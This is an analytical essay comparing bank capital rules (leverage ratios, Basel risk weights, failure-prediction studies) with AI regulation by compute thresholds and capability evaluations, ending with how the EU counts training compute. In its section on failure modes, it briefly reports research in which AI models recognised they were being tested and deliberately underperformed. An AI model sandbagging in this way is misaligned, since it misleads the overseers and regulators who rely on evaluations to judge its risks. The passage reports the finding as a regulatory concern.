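# Detailed technical rules versus simple robust limits in AI regulation

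## Simple and detailed rules in banking and in AI law

Governments that regulate a risky activity can measure the risk crudely or finely. A crude measure rests on one fact that outsiders can check, such as how much a bank has borrowed. A fine measure is meant to track the risk itself, which takes many estimates that the regulated firm often supplies. Bank supervisors have disagreed since the 1980s about how far to trust each kind. Legislators working on artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar choice. A law can single out AI models by the amount of computation used to train them, or it can require developers to test what their models can do and manage the dangers they find.

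Several writers, and at least one very senior bank regulator, think AI law should borrow from bank regulation. They may be right, but experience with banks is a guide only where AI and banking work alike, and judging that takes some knowledge of the bank rules.

### Two ratios for one bank

A bank pays for its loans and investments partly with money it owes to others, such as depositors, and partly with money that belongs to its owners, which is roughly its capital. Capital is funding that the bank does not have to pay back, though people often talk about it as if it were cash in a vault. When assets lose value, the owners' money absorbs the loss, and depositors are covered until that money runs out. Supervisors therefore require a minimum level of capital, but there is disagreement about what to measure it against.

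One answer is everything the bank has at stake:

Leverage ratio = capital ÷ total exposure

The other answer scales each asset by an estimate of its riskiness, the risk weight, before adding the assets up:

Risk-weighted capital ratio = capital ÷ (weight₁ × asset₁ + weight₂ × asset₂ + …)

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets the international minimums for both. The Committee is made up of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions and meets at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Switzerland. BIS's *Basel III leverage ratio framework and disclosure requirements* sets the leverage ratio at no less than 3%. This ratio divides a bank's "Tier 1" capital, which is strictly defined and consists mainly of shareholders' equity, by its exposures on and off the balance sheet. For the risk-weighted ratio, the Committee's 2004 rules require total capital of at least 8%.

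A bank with $100bn of assets and $3bn of capital might hold $60bn of government bonds with a risk weight of 0% and $40bn of mortgages with a risk weight of 35%. Its risk-weighted assets are 0 × 60 + 0.35 × 40 = $14bn, so its risk-weighted ratio is 3 ÷ 14, or about 21%. This is more than two and a half times the 8% minimum, and the bank could truthfully call itself very well capitalised. Its leverage ratio is 3 ÷ 100, or 3%, which is the lowest the rules allow, and a 3% fall in the value of its assets would wipe out its capital.

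Without the leverage ratio, this bank could hold $100bn of assets with $1.12bn of capital, which is 8% of its $14bn of risk-weighted assets. A fall of a little over 1% in the value of its assets would then wipe out that capital.

The zero weight in the example comes from BIS standards, which give it to the debt of governments rated AAA to AA–, because such governments hardly ever default. But existing bonds also lose value when interest rates rise. The American banks that failed in March 2023 held large amounts of US Treasury bonds at a zero weight and mortgage securities at a low one, and they had not protected themselves against rising rates. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, cites those failures to argue that the leverage ratio is the better of the two rules.

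The leverage ratio also has a weakness, because it ignores how risky a bank's assets are. Suppose a second bank also has $3bn of capital and $100bn of assets, but all its assets are loans to shaky companies, with a risk weight of 100%. Its leverage ratio is 3%, the same as the first bank's. The supervisor can see the extra risk only in the risk-weighted ratio, which is also 3% here and far below the minimum. A bank that faces only a leverage limit even has a reason to sell its safe bonds and buy risky loans, since both use up the same capital and the loans earn more.

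### From five weights to several million calculations

Central bank governors set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of a German bank, Herstatt. According to BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, its first capital accord came in 1988, under the pressure of the Latin American debt crisis, and introduced a minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets of 8%. The accord, now called Basel I, was simple even though it weighted assets by risk. Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech in favour of simpler financial rules, count 30 pages and five weights for broad classes of asset. A banker could do the calculation with pen and paper. The accord's drafters knew it was crude, and meant it as a backstop to the bank's own judgement of risk that would still hold when that judgement was wrong.

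Banks soon found ways around these broad categories, and critics complained that the weights were too blunt. In 1996 the Committee let banks use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed against swings in market prices. Basel II extended this permission to loans in 2004, and it was designed so that banks adopting more sophisticated models could expect lower capital charges. The text had grown to 347 pages. Haldane and Madouros estimate that the number of calculations for a large bank had risen to several million, from single figures a generation earlier. They think regulation went wrong in 1996, because from then on regulated banks helped set their own capital requirements.

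The financial crisis of 2007–09 began as Basel II was coming into force. According to the Basel Committee's account in the BIS history, many people stopped believing the risk-weighted ratios that banks reported, and the Committee's analyses found a worrying amount of variation in how banks calculated them. Basel III, agreed in 2010, kept the risk weights, raised the requirements and added the leverage ratio. The Basel Committee (2011) describes the leverage ratio as a backstop and as protection against "model risk and measurement error", in effect acknowledging that the detailed calculation may be wrong. A further reform in 2017 added an "output floor", which prevents a bank's own models from reducing its risk-weighted assets below a set fraction of what the standard formula gives. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), which tries to apply Basel III to AI, gives that fraction as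 72.5%.

So the bank regulators never chose between the two kinds of rule. They ended up with both, in a rulebook of 616 pages by 2010, and they are still moving the balance. American agencies finalised a revision of the leverage rule for the largest banks in 2025, as Freshfields reports, and on 19 March 2026 they proposed significant changes to the risk-based requirements, which Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) sets out. Anyone who says that banking has proved the superiority of simple rules, or of detailed ones, is claiming more than the bank regulators do. (Haldane and Madouros have evidence on the simple side, from the banks that failed in the crisis.)

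### What AI law measures

The crude measure in AI is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk". A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, used 10^26, ten times as much.

These figures are thresholds. When a model's training compute passes one, the developer takes on legal duties. A measured quantity that starts duties in this way is called a trigger. Compute has a practical advantage as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably during training, so a developer cannot know in advance whether a rule about abilities will apply. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes this point,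 but also notes that compute is a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for the harm it may cause. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes the broader criticism that thresholds focus on whatever can be measured, even when the underlying risk cannot be.

The finer measures are meant to track harm more closely. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, for example whether it can find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. A capability tier is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, that requires stated safeguards once a model reaches it. A safety framework is the developer's written account of how it will assess and reduce severe risks. The framework defines the tiers, evaluations show which tier a new model has reached, and the tier determines the protections required, such as tighter security or limits on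 who may use the model. Each step takes judgement, and at present the developer exercises much of it.

### Rules and principles

The distinction between rules and principles is separate from the one between simple and detailed requirements. A rule fixes conduct in advance, while a principle states an aim and leaves the conduct open. Schuett and colleagues illustrate the difference with two possible requirements for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is a principle, and a requirement to evaluate each model for dangerous capabilities by a named protocol is a rule. Developers know what a rule requires of them, and an agency can enforce it at low cost, but it becomes outdated quickly and encourages box-ticking. A principle adapts better and suits a regulator who does not yet know which conduct would serve the aim, but it is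 vaguer and costs more to enforce.

In banking, both simple limits and detailed regulation can take the form of rules. The 3% leverage ratio is a rule, and so are the hundreds of pages on risk weights. "Manage your risks prudently" is a principle, and it is shorter than either. In 1996 and 2004, the regulator took another approach, keeping a precise formula but letting the bank supply the numbers. Schuett and colleagues allow for this by asking separately how specific a requirement should be and who should specify it.

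For AI, they recommend starting mostly with principles, supervising closely how developers apply them, building up the regulator's expertise quickly, and writing more rules as knowledge improves. Their stated assumptions include that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that developers' incentives differ from the public's, and that a regulator can judge a company's practices better than it can prescribe them. They say someone who rejects these assumptions may reasonably want more rules from the start. The recommendation depends heavily on the assumption about the regulator, because supervising by principle takes staff who can tell a good safety argument from a bad one. An agency without such staff can enforce little except the developer's own opinion.

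### The proposed mapping

The comparison between banking and AI comes down to three pairs.

| In banking | In AI law | What the two share |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | Compute threshold | One quantity, with no estimate of how dangerous each item is |
| Risk weights | Evaluations | Stricter treatment for whatever looks more dangerous |
| Banks' internal models | Developers' own tests | The regulated firm produces the estimate |

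This is a hypothesis to be tested, and the top row already looks doubtful. Under BIS standards, a bank must meet the leverage ratio at all times, so the ratio directly limits how much exposure the bank can take on. A developer that crosses a compute threshold, however, can usually carry on, with more duties. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Koessler and colleagues, supports this use of compute thresholds, arguing that compute should serve as an initial filter for finding models of potential concern and never as the test of whether a risk is acceptable.

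The closer parallel in banking may be the size threshold that decides which banks get the strictest supervision. Mehta's paper pairs the EU's "systemic risk" category with the extra requirements for globally important banks, and does not include the leverage ratio in its list of borrowed mechanisms. Size thresholds have a mixed record. The 2023 INSEAD Knowledge article *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* points out that Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank were both too small for the Federal Reserve's strictest scrutiny when they collapsed, but their failure still threatened the wider system.

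Risk weights are also an imperfect analogy for evaluations, because a weight is a number that goes directly into a formula, while someone has to decide what follows from an evaluation's findings.

The last pair in the table looks the strongest, since a bank choosing the assumptions in its model and a developer choosing how hard to test its own product have the same conflict of interest. Even so, the banks had some historical data, though Haldane and Madouros complain that a typical credit-risk model draws on only 20 to 30 years of it, barely one crisis cycle. According to the INSEAD article, there is no such history for AI catastrophes.

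### Proposals to give AI developers capital requirements

Verdict reported that Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee, urged world leaders to treat financial regulation as a blueprint for regulating AI. Two more specific proposals from 2026 both borrow the risk-weighted part of bank regulation.

Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a scheme modelled on emissions trading. A regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs and auction tradable permits. Independent evaluations would set a multiplier for each developer. In a hypothetical case, a developer whose good safeguards earned a multiplier of 0.8 would need permits for only 8 × 10^25 operations to do a run of 10^26, so safety work would save it money. Christoph explicitly compares the scheme with risk-weighted bank capital, including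 the problem of gaming, and concludes that imperfect pricing is better than none. That conclusion depends on the multipliers being roughly right. If they are wrong in ways developers can predict, the scheme will give discounts for measures that do little for safety.

Mehta's is the fuller scholarly version. It concerns models that laboratories use internally, and it translates six parts of Basel III, among them risk-weighted buffers, public disclosure, and the "living wills" in which banks plan their own orderly closure. The buffers are not money. They are precautions such as cutting a model off from networks, restricting its tools, slowing its deployment or ordering more audits, and three scores determine how many of them a model needs. The main score is

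Effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. The third score is the number of hours expert testers have spent attacking the model, with hours counting more if the testers are independent or have full access. The fourth measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Few hours or poor consistency would mean a larger buffer.

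Because the main score is a product, it is near zero whenever one factor is near zero. A very capable model in a sealed test environment has a reach near zero, and therefore a score near zero, however much compute went into it. To prevent this, Mehta sets a minimum value for reach above a certain level of capability. Basel had the same problem with government bonds. A large holding with a weight of zero adds nothing to the total, so a minimum has to be added.

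Mehta also acknowledges where the analogy fails. Capability does not appear on a balance sheet that an auditor can check. No market continuously reprices a laboratory's risk, and no central bank is ready to intervene when the buffers prove too thin. The paper reports no experiments, and its weights are placeholders. Mehta also raises the objection that such a system might import "the appearance of rigour" without the conditions that make bank ratios work, and answers that pilot exercises would either calibrate the scores or show them to be useless. That is a reasonable research plan, but it does not yet justify putting the scores into law.

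A law could also copy bank capital rules more literally and require a developer to hold capital in proportion to the estimated danger of its models. This would make dangerous models more expensive for developers and set aside money for compensation. But bank capital works because a bank's losses are financial, so capital can absorb them. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, a reserve on the developer's books can't absorb the harm. The requirement would work as a tax on risk or a kind of insurance, and its advocates would do better to defend it as one of those.

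### Four failures to watch for

Both kinds of rule can go wrong in the same four ways, though not equally often. One is gaming, where a firm improves the number without reducing the danger. Banks did this by choosing convenient assumptions for their models, and a developer could do it by testing half-heartedly. AI adds a problem that banking lacks, because the thing being tested can respond to the test. Mehta cites research in which models recognised that they were being evaluated and deliberately underperformed.

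Risk-shifting means moving risk to where a rule does not measure it. A bank does this when it swaps bonds for risky loans under a leverage limit, or buys large amounts of zero-weighted bonds under a risk-weighted rule. Christoph expects some AI developers to split their training workloads so that each part stays below a compute threshold.

Detailed rules are likely to go out of date faster in AI than they did in banking. Sixteen years passed between Basel I and Basel II. Mehta estimates that AI capabilities advance in cycles of weeks to quarters, so a compute figure or test protocol written into law may be out of date before the legislature next meets.

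The last failure is that regulators become overloaded. Haldane and Madouros report that a British bank's regulatory return could have about 150 entries in 1974 and more than 7,500 by 2012. The number of British financial supervisors rose almost forty-fold over roughly the same period, yet they did not foresee the financial crisis. According to the INSEAD article, the gap in knowledge between firm and supervisor is wider in AI than in finance, so an agency that cannot check a developer's evaluations will have to trust the developer's results.

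## When simple rules beat detailed ones, and whether frontier AI meets the conditions

The debate about AI rules has no test comparable to the one the banking crisis provided for capital rules. Between 2007 and 2009, dozens of very large banks failed or needed a government rescue. Most had already reported the figures needed to calculate both their leverage ratio and their risk-weighted ratio, so researchers could use 2006 data to compare how well the two ratios predicted which banks would get into trouble.

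### Which ratio gave the better warning

Haldane and Madouros looked at about 100 banks with more than $100bn of assets at the end of 2006. They counted 37 as failures because the authorities wound them up or the government stepped in. The failed banks' risk-weighted capital ratios were not significantly different from the survivors'. The failed banks' leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a difference significant at the 1% level. In a regression that included both ratios, only the leverage ratio predicted failure.

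Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, extended the comparison to 116 banks in 25 countries, of which 42 failed, and to eleven indicators. For each indicator they searched for the cutoff that best separated failures from survivors, and scored it like this:

Score = 0.5 × (false-alarm rate − hit rate)

The hit rate is the share of failed banks that the cutoff catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of surviving banks that it wrongly flags. A perfect indicator scores −0.5 and a useless one scores 0.

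| Indicator, end of 2006 | Flag the bank if | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | below 4.15% | −0.20 |
| Borrowing from markets and other financial firms ("wholesale funding") | above $177bn | −0.20 |
| Loans ÷ deposits | above 1.42 | −0.17 |
| Risk-weighted capital ratio | below 8.72% | −0.11 |
| Net stable funding ratio, which weights funding by how likely it is to stay | below 1.02 | −0.07 |

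The leverage cutoff correctly flagged 74% of the banks that failed and wrongly flagged 35% of those that survived, so it is useful but not accurate enough to justify closing a bank on its own.

The evidence is also weaker than two independent studies would provide, because Haldane and Madouros presented early results from the project that Aikman and colleagues later published. The risk-weighted ratios that banks reported for 2006 were still Basel I ratios, so the "complex" measure that leverage outperformed was fairly simple. Aikman and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of exercise can't show how well the Basel II models would have performed.

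### Why ignoring information can help

Casellina, Castren and colleagues (2026) write both capital rules in the same form: a weighted average of the bank's assets must be less than its equity. The leverage ratio's equal weights need no estimating. Risk weights do, and estimates can be wrong in two ways. Statisticians separate them:

Prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far off a method is on average, over all the samples it might have seen. Variance is how much its answer changes from one sample to the next. Noise is the part that no method could predict. A rule that ignores information usually has more bias. A model with many adjustable parameters has less bias, but it also fits the chance features of its sample, which gives it more variance.

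Suppose a bank makes two kinds of loan, and each year 2% of one kind and 4% of the other default. A crude rule uses 3% for both. It is off by one percentage point each time, so its average squared error is 1, and it has no variance because it estimates nothing. A detailed rule estimates each rate from past loans. With 100 past loans of each kind, defaulting independently, its estimates are right on average but vary widely, and their average squared error is 2.9, so the crude rule is more accurate. With 1,000 loans of each kind, the detailed rule's error falls to 0.29, and it becomes the more accurate of the two. The rules are equally accurate at 290 loans of each kind.

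The crude rule still needed a good guess, because simplicity removes variance but not bias. If the supervisor had assumed 10% instead of 3%, the average squared error would have been 50, and the detailed rule would have been more accurate even with only ten past loans of each kind.

Real loans do not default independently, which makes it harder to estimate the losses that the detailed rule depends on. A class of loans might lose 1% in an ordinary year and 20% in a crisis year, with a crisis one year in 25 on average. The long-run average loss is then 1.76%. A bank that looks back over five years will find no crisis 82% of the time and estimate the loss at 1%. If the five years include one crisis, it will estimate 4.8%. Its estimate is never close to the right figure, and it holds the least capital after a long calm. Even with 20 years of data, it would find no crisis 44% of the time.

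Aikman and colleagues tested this on default rates for company bonds from 1920 to 2011. They cut the data into overlapping ten-year blocks and drew blocks at random to build 100 artificial histories of 100,000 periods each. They then applied three capital rules to a loan portfolio modelled on those of four large British banks. Basel I requires £8 of capital for every £100 of company loans, whoever the borrower is. Basel II's standardised approach requires between £1.60 and £12, depending on the borrower's credit rating. Under Basel II's internal ratings-based approach, the bank estimates the probability of default itself and puts it into a formula meant to let losses exceed capital only once in 1,000 years. In this test, the estimate was based on the previous five years.

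In the simulation, losses exceeded the model-based capital about ten times as often as that, but never exceeded the capital required by the two simpler rules. The comparison somewhat favoured the simpler rules, because the model required only two-thirds as much capital and ran without the small floor that the real rules place under a bank's estimates. But the standardised rule still did better when the researchers scaled its weights so that both rules required the same capital on average. The model's performance also tended to get worse as extreme years became more extreme.

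For the riskiest loans, rated CCC or lower, the ranking reversed. Losses exceeded capital in 30% of periods under Basel I and in 6.4% under the model, which required two to three times as much capital as the simple rules. A flat £8 was far too little for these loans, which is an example of bias.

Two changes made the model much better. With about 20 years of data, it roughly met its one-in-a-thousand target. When the researchers stopped its default estimates from falling below half the historical rate, losses never exceeded capital on loans rated B or better, and the model generally required less capital than the standardised rule. So the best performer for those loans was a detailed model with a crude floor, although setting that floor requires a record of past defaults.

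Haldane and Madouros found the same effect of small samples in data on American banks. They built a model from five standard indicators of a bank's health (capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity), fitted it to random samples of banks, and used it to predict failures among other banks. When fitted to 100 banks, the model did worse than any of the five indicators alone, and worse even than assuming that every bank had the average chance of failing. When fitted to 1,000 banks, it did better than that assumption but still worse than the liquidity indicator alone. In a separate test on artificial share prices, fitting the true model took more than 100,000 days of data, about 400 years, to give better forecasts than fitting a much simpler one.

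### Did leverage predict well because nobody limited it?

Haldane and Madouros presented their paper at the Kansas City Fed's 2012 conference in Jackson Hole, where José De Gregorio, a former governor of Chile's central bank, endorsed its spirit in his comment but questioned its inference. He argued that banks all make sure to meet whatever limit the regulator sets, so the regulated measure no longer separates weak banks from strong ones, and an unregulated measure becomes more informative. Most of the banks in the sample had faced limits on their risk-weighted ratios but none on leverage. De Gregorio thought that if regulators had limited leverage instead, the risk-weighted ratio would have been the better predictor.

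Haldane and Madouros found some evidence for this themselves. They repeated their comparison on about 8,500 mostly small American banks, 442 of which had failed since 2007. In this sample the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio was not statistically significant even at the 10% level. One explanation they offered is that the leverage limit American banks already had to meet may have pushed them towards riskier assets, which only the risk-weighted ratio would show. The other is that small banks may run simpler risks, which a detailed measure can capture.

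The results of Aikman and colleagues help to choose between these explanations. Their sample includes very large American banks, which had a leverage limit, and leverage predicted failure less well among them than among the other banks. Simple risks can't explain the difference, because these American banks had complicated ones. De Gregorio's account looks better, though a sample of 116 banks can't contain many large American ones. Regulating a good indicator may therefore make it less reliable, which should worry anyone who wants to turn one into a rule.

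De Gregorio also doubted that regulators could know which simple rule to pick. Haldane and Madouros compare a good supervisor to a dog that catches a frisbee without knowing any physics. But the dog, like an expert billiards player, has learned through trial and error, and regulators get little such practice because large financial crises hopefully come only once or twice a century. De Gregorio wanted a few simple limits on key quantities, complemented by more complex regulation.

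The Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion* records the argument that followed. Erkki Liikanen, then governor of the Bank of Finland, asked whether the simple limits were supposed to replace risk weights or complement them. If they were complements, he said, the result wouldn't be simple, though it could make sense. Patrick Honohan, then governor of Ireland's central bank, thought supervisors who rely on discretion are applying very complicated rules that they leave unwritten so that banks can't game them. Adam Posen, an economist, objected to the proposal's reliance on discretion because he thought the point of simple rules was to constrain supervisors. Haldane admitted he did not know what the simplified rulebook would look like. He also said he had given great weight to avoiding catastrophe and rather less to the ordinary provision of financial services.

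### Several simple measures at once

Later work mostly supports Liikanen's "complement" position. Aikman and colleagues built a short decision tree that checks four simple measures in turn. A bank gets a red flag if its leverage ratio is below 4.1% or the stock-market value of its equity is below 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets. Any other bank gets a green flag if it has less than $177bn of wholesale funding or its loans are less than 1.4 times its deposits, and a red flag otherwise.

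The Swiss bank UBS gets a red flag at the first step because its leverage ratio was 1.7%, even though its market value and deposits looked healthy. A regression would have let those good figures offset the bad one. The American bank Wachovia gets a green flag at the last step, but it failed, partly because of its very large subprime mortgage holdings.

The tree caught 82% of the failed banks but also flagged half of the survivors. By the researchers' own score, that is slightly worse than the leverage ratio alone. The tree beats the leverage ratio only if catching an extra percentage point of failed banks matters nearly twice as much as avoiding false alarms on an extra percentage point of survivors. Someone who fears catastrophe as much as Haldane does would probably accept that weighting. On banks held back from the fitting, trees of this kind did about as well as a standard regression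 on the same measures.

*The more the merrier?* (Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues, 2021) tested combinations of requirements more directly, on global banks in 2005 and 2006. In the simplest set-up, as Buckmann and colleagues explain in a Bank of England blog post, a bank counts as likely to fail if it misses any one of several thresholds, such as a leverage ratio of 3% or a risk-weighted ratio of 8.5%. When the aim was to catch a high proportion of the failures, combining leverage, risk-weighted capital and stable funding gave fewer false alarms than using any of the three alone, and each threshold could be less strict. To catch nearly every failing bank with leverage alone, a regulator has to set the limit so high that many sound banks miss it too. The limit can be lower if other measures catch some of the failures.

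This evidence comes from only one crisis, and Sujit Kapadia, then an economist at the Bank of England, worked on both papers. But the evidence fits the simulation, in which a detailed model with a simple floor did best on most loans. The risk-weighted ratio was a poor predictor on its own but added some predictive value to the combination.

### The conditions

On this evidence, a simple rule is likely to do better than a detailed one when:

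- there are few past cases compared with the number of things the detailed rule has to estimate;
- the losses that matter are rare and extreme, so that a calm record says little about them;
- the relationship between what the rule measures and the harm keeps changing;
- there is a simple indicator that somebody has checked against the harm and found to track it.

Scarce data, extreme losses and unstable relationships are reasons to distrust a detailed rule, but they don't justify trusting any particular simple rule. The supervisor who assumed a 10% default rate used a simple rule that performed badly.

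### Scarce data, extreme losses and unstable relationships in AI

Data on frontier AI is certainly scarce. Developers have trained few frontier models, each generation differs from the one before, and the incidents so far have not included a catastrophe on the scale these laws are meant to prevent. A formula like Mehta's compute-at-risk score would have less relevant data to draw on than the bank model with 100 past loans.

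Most detailed AI rules, however, are not formulas. An evaluation that checks whether a model can break into a computer network tests the model directly, much as a bank examiner goes through a borrower's accounts. It can go wrong, but not by overfitting a short history, because it doesn't estimate anything from past disasters. So the best statistical argument against detailed bank rules applies to only part of what AI laws require, where someone has to say how much harm a given test result implies. That estimate would need a record of past disasters, which is missing.

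The losses could also be extreme. A legislator who weighs catastrophe as heavily as Haldane does should accept many false alarms, provided that they do little harm. A false alarm under a trigger requires the developer to run some tests and file reports, whereas under a hard limit it stops a harmless model. The argument is therefore stronger for a low trigger than for a low limit.

Relationships in AI are less stable than in banking. A dollar of equity absorbs a dollar of losses in any decade, but developers can train a more capable model with 10^25 operations each year because they keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. They also improve models after the main training run, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites estimates that such improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. This instability is a good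 argument against writing a detailed test protocol into law, and an equally good one against writing in a compute figure.

### Does compute track the harm?

The leverage ratio was supported by a mechanism, since losses wipe out a bank with little equity sooner than one with a lot, and by a check against 42 actual bank failures. Compute has some mechanism behind it, but it has not been checked against actual failures.

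Heim and Koessler, who are among the leading defenders of using compute as a proxy for risk, link the two in three steps. More training compute goes with lower loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its data, and this relationship is regular enough that researchers call it a scaling law. Lower loss usually goes with greater capability, but less smoothly. Some abilities seem to appear in jumps, and on some tasks larger models did worse for a while. Greater capability tends to bring greater risk, but the risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society copes with attacks and failures. Because each link is imperfect, Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

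Correlation weakens quickly along a chain like this. If, to use invented numbers, each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Compute would then account for about a quarter of the variation in risk. Nobody knows the real figures, least of all for the link between capability and risk.

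The link between compute and capability has also weakened in recent models. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pre-training, the large initial training run, because later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much. They warned that pre-training might become less important, but expected any such change to be gradual. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before answering, which did better on mathematics than larger models without that training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, its less capable predecessor from earlier that year. If so, a compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

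These cases are a weaker objection to a threshold set far below both models. If GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 both passed 10^25 operations, as seems likely, the EU's threshold covers both, regardless of which used more. Compute is poor at ranking frontier models against each other, but it can still be good at separating them from the thousands of small models that nobody needs to regulate. Defenders of compute thresholds need only this second claim, which is much weaker than the one researchers tested for leverage.

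Even the weaker claim can't be checked the way Aikman and colleagues checked leverage. The hit rate would be the share of catastrophic models that fall above the threshold, but there have been no catastrophic models. Every model above the threshold has so far been a false alarm, so there is no way to tell whether 10^25 is a better figure than 10^24 or 10^26. The threshold may still be useful, because a precaution against something rare will produce only false alarms for a long time.

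Researchers can at least compare compute with evaluation results, but evaluations are the detailed measure that compute was supposed to let regulators avoid. In banking, researchers could test how well the simple and detailed measures each predicted an event independent of both. The evidence for compute, however, comes from evaluations, so it would be odd to argue for compute on the ground that evaluations can't be trusted.

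### Hooker's objection and the first-filter reply

*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, is the best-known critique of compute thresholds. Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that anyone who relies on a threshold overestimates how well people can predict which abilities appear at which scale. Small models increasingly outperform larger ones, so she expects a fixed threshold to miss dangerous models and soon become obsolete.

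Heim and Koessler accept most of this but reply that Hooker has misjudged what the threshold is for. They think a crude measure should trigger only cheap and provisional requirements, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model, while costly and definitive ones should depend on a better measure. The developer could drop any early precaution that the tests showed to be unnecessary. They give examples from other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration, and carries out a full risk assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users.

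They also point out that a first filter has to work early, as compute does and most of the alternatives do not. Cloud companies can verify compute without seeing the model's design. It also tracks cost: by their estimate, 10^25 operations cost about $7m in computing and 10^26 about $70m, so a threshold leaves small developers alone. And a developer can't easily cheat by using less, because with the same methods less compute gives a weaker model. (With better methods it need not, which is Hooker's point.)

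Treating the threshold as a first filter works well for models that it catches by mistake, since the evaluation can clear them. It does much less for dangerous models below the threshold, such as Hooker's small, capable ones, because the filter never sends them on to the evaluation.

In Aikman and colleagues' decision tree, a low leverage ratio is enough to flag a bank, but a high one never clears it, because they did not think it sensible to clear a bank on that number alone. A compute threshold, used as the only filter, does clear every model below it on one number. Legislators can reduce the risk of wrongly clearing a model by setting the threshold low, though this causes more false alarms, or by adding other triggers, as Buckmann and colleagues did with their three ratios. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability evaluations or the number of users, though they note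 that neither is available early enough to replace compute.

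## How training compute is counted and what it triggers in law

A compute threshold can only serve as a first filter if developers and regulators agree on how to count training compute. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold in one sentence, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) take about five more pages to explain how to calculate that total. The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

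### Two ways to estimate a training run

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. During training it predicts the next token (the forward pass), and the training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change (the backward pass). Parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations per token. The backward pass takes about twice as many, so the total is six:

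Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable model that Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the 10^26 that US state laws use. The formula leaves out some operations, chiefly those that relate tokens to one another, which grow with the length of the text. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives 4.06 × 10^25 for a more detailed count of the same model, a difference of about 6%.

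For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the active parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters that uses 40 billion per token takes a tenth as much compute to train as an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text.

The second method ignores the model's design and looks at the machines:

Training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

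Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that a training run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend some time waiting for data. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, these chips would take about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. An outsider who knew the chips and the training time, but had to guess the utilisation within the usual range, could estimate anywhere from 1.9 × 10^25 to 5.7 × 10^25 operations.

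For 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to use both methods, the two estimates differed on average by a factor of 1.4. Erben and colleagues therefore wanted developers to report both estimates and regulators to use their geometric mean. The Commission instead lets a developer use any method it believes to be accurate within 30% of the figure it reports. A developer could conclude in good faith that its model took 8 × 10^24 operations, and that it owes no notification, when the true number was 1.04 × 10^25. The average gap between the two methods is wider than this 30% margin, so for a model near the threshold, the choice of method can determine whether the developer has to notify.

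### What counts as training

To use either formula, someone must first decide which work to include. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, notes that there is no agreed standard for this, and that most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run. The AI Act's preamble is broader and includes all activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission derives from this a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and then lists exceptions.

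The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, published narrower guidance in 2024. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, report that this guidance would count only end-to-end training and exclude discarded branches of development. They object that developers could then leave large parts of a project uncounted. Their first principle is to count everything the developer spends on the project, whether or not the final model strictly needed it.

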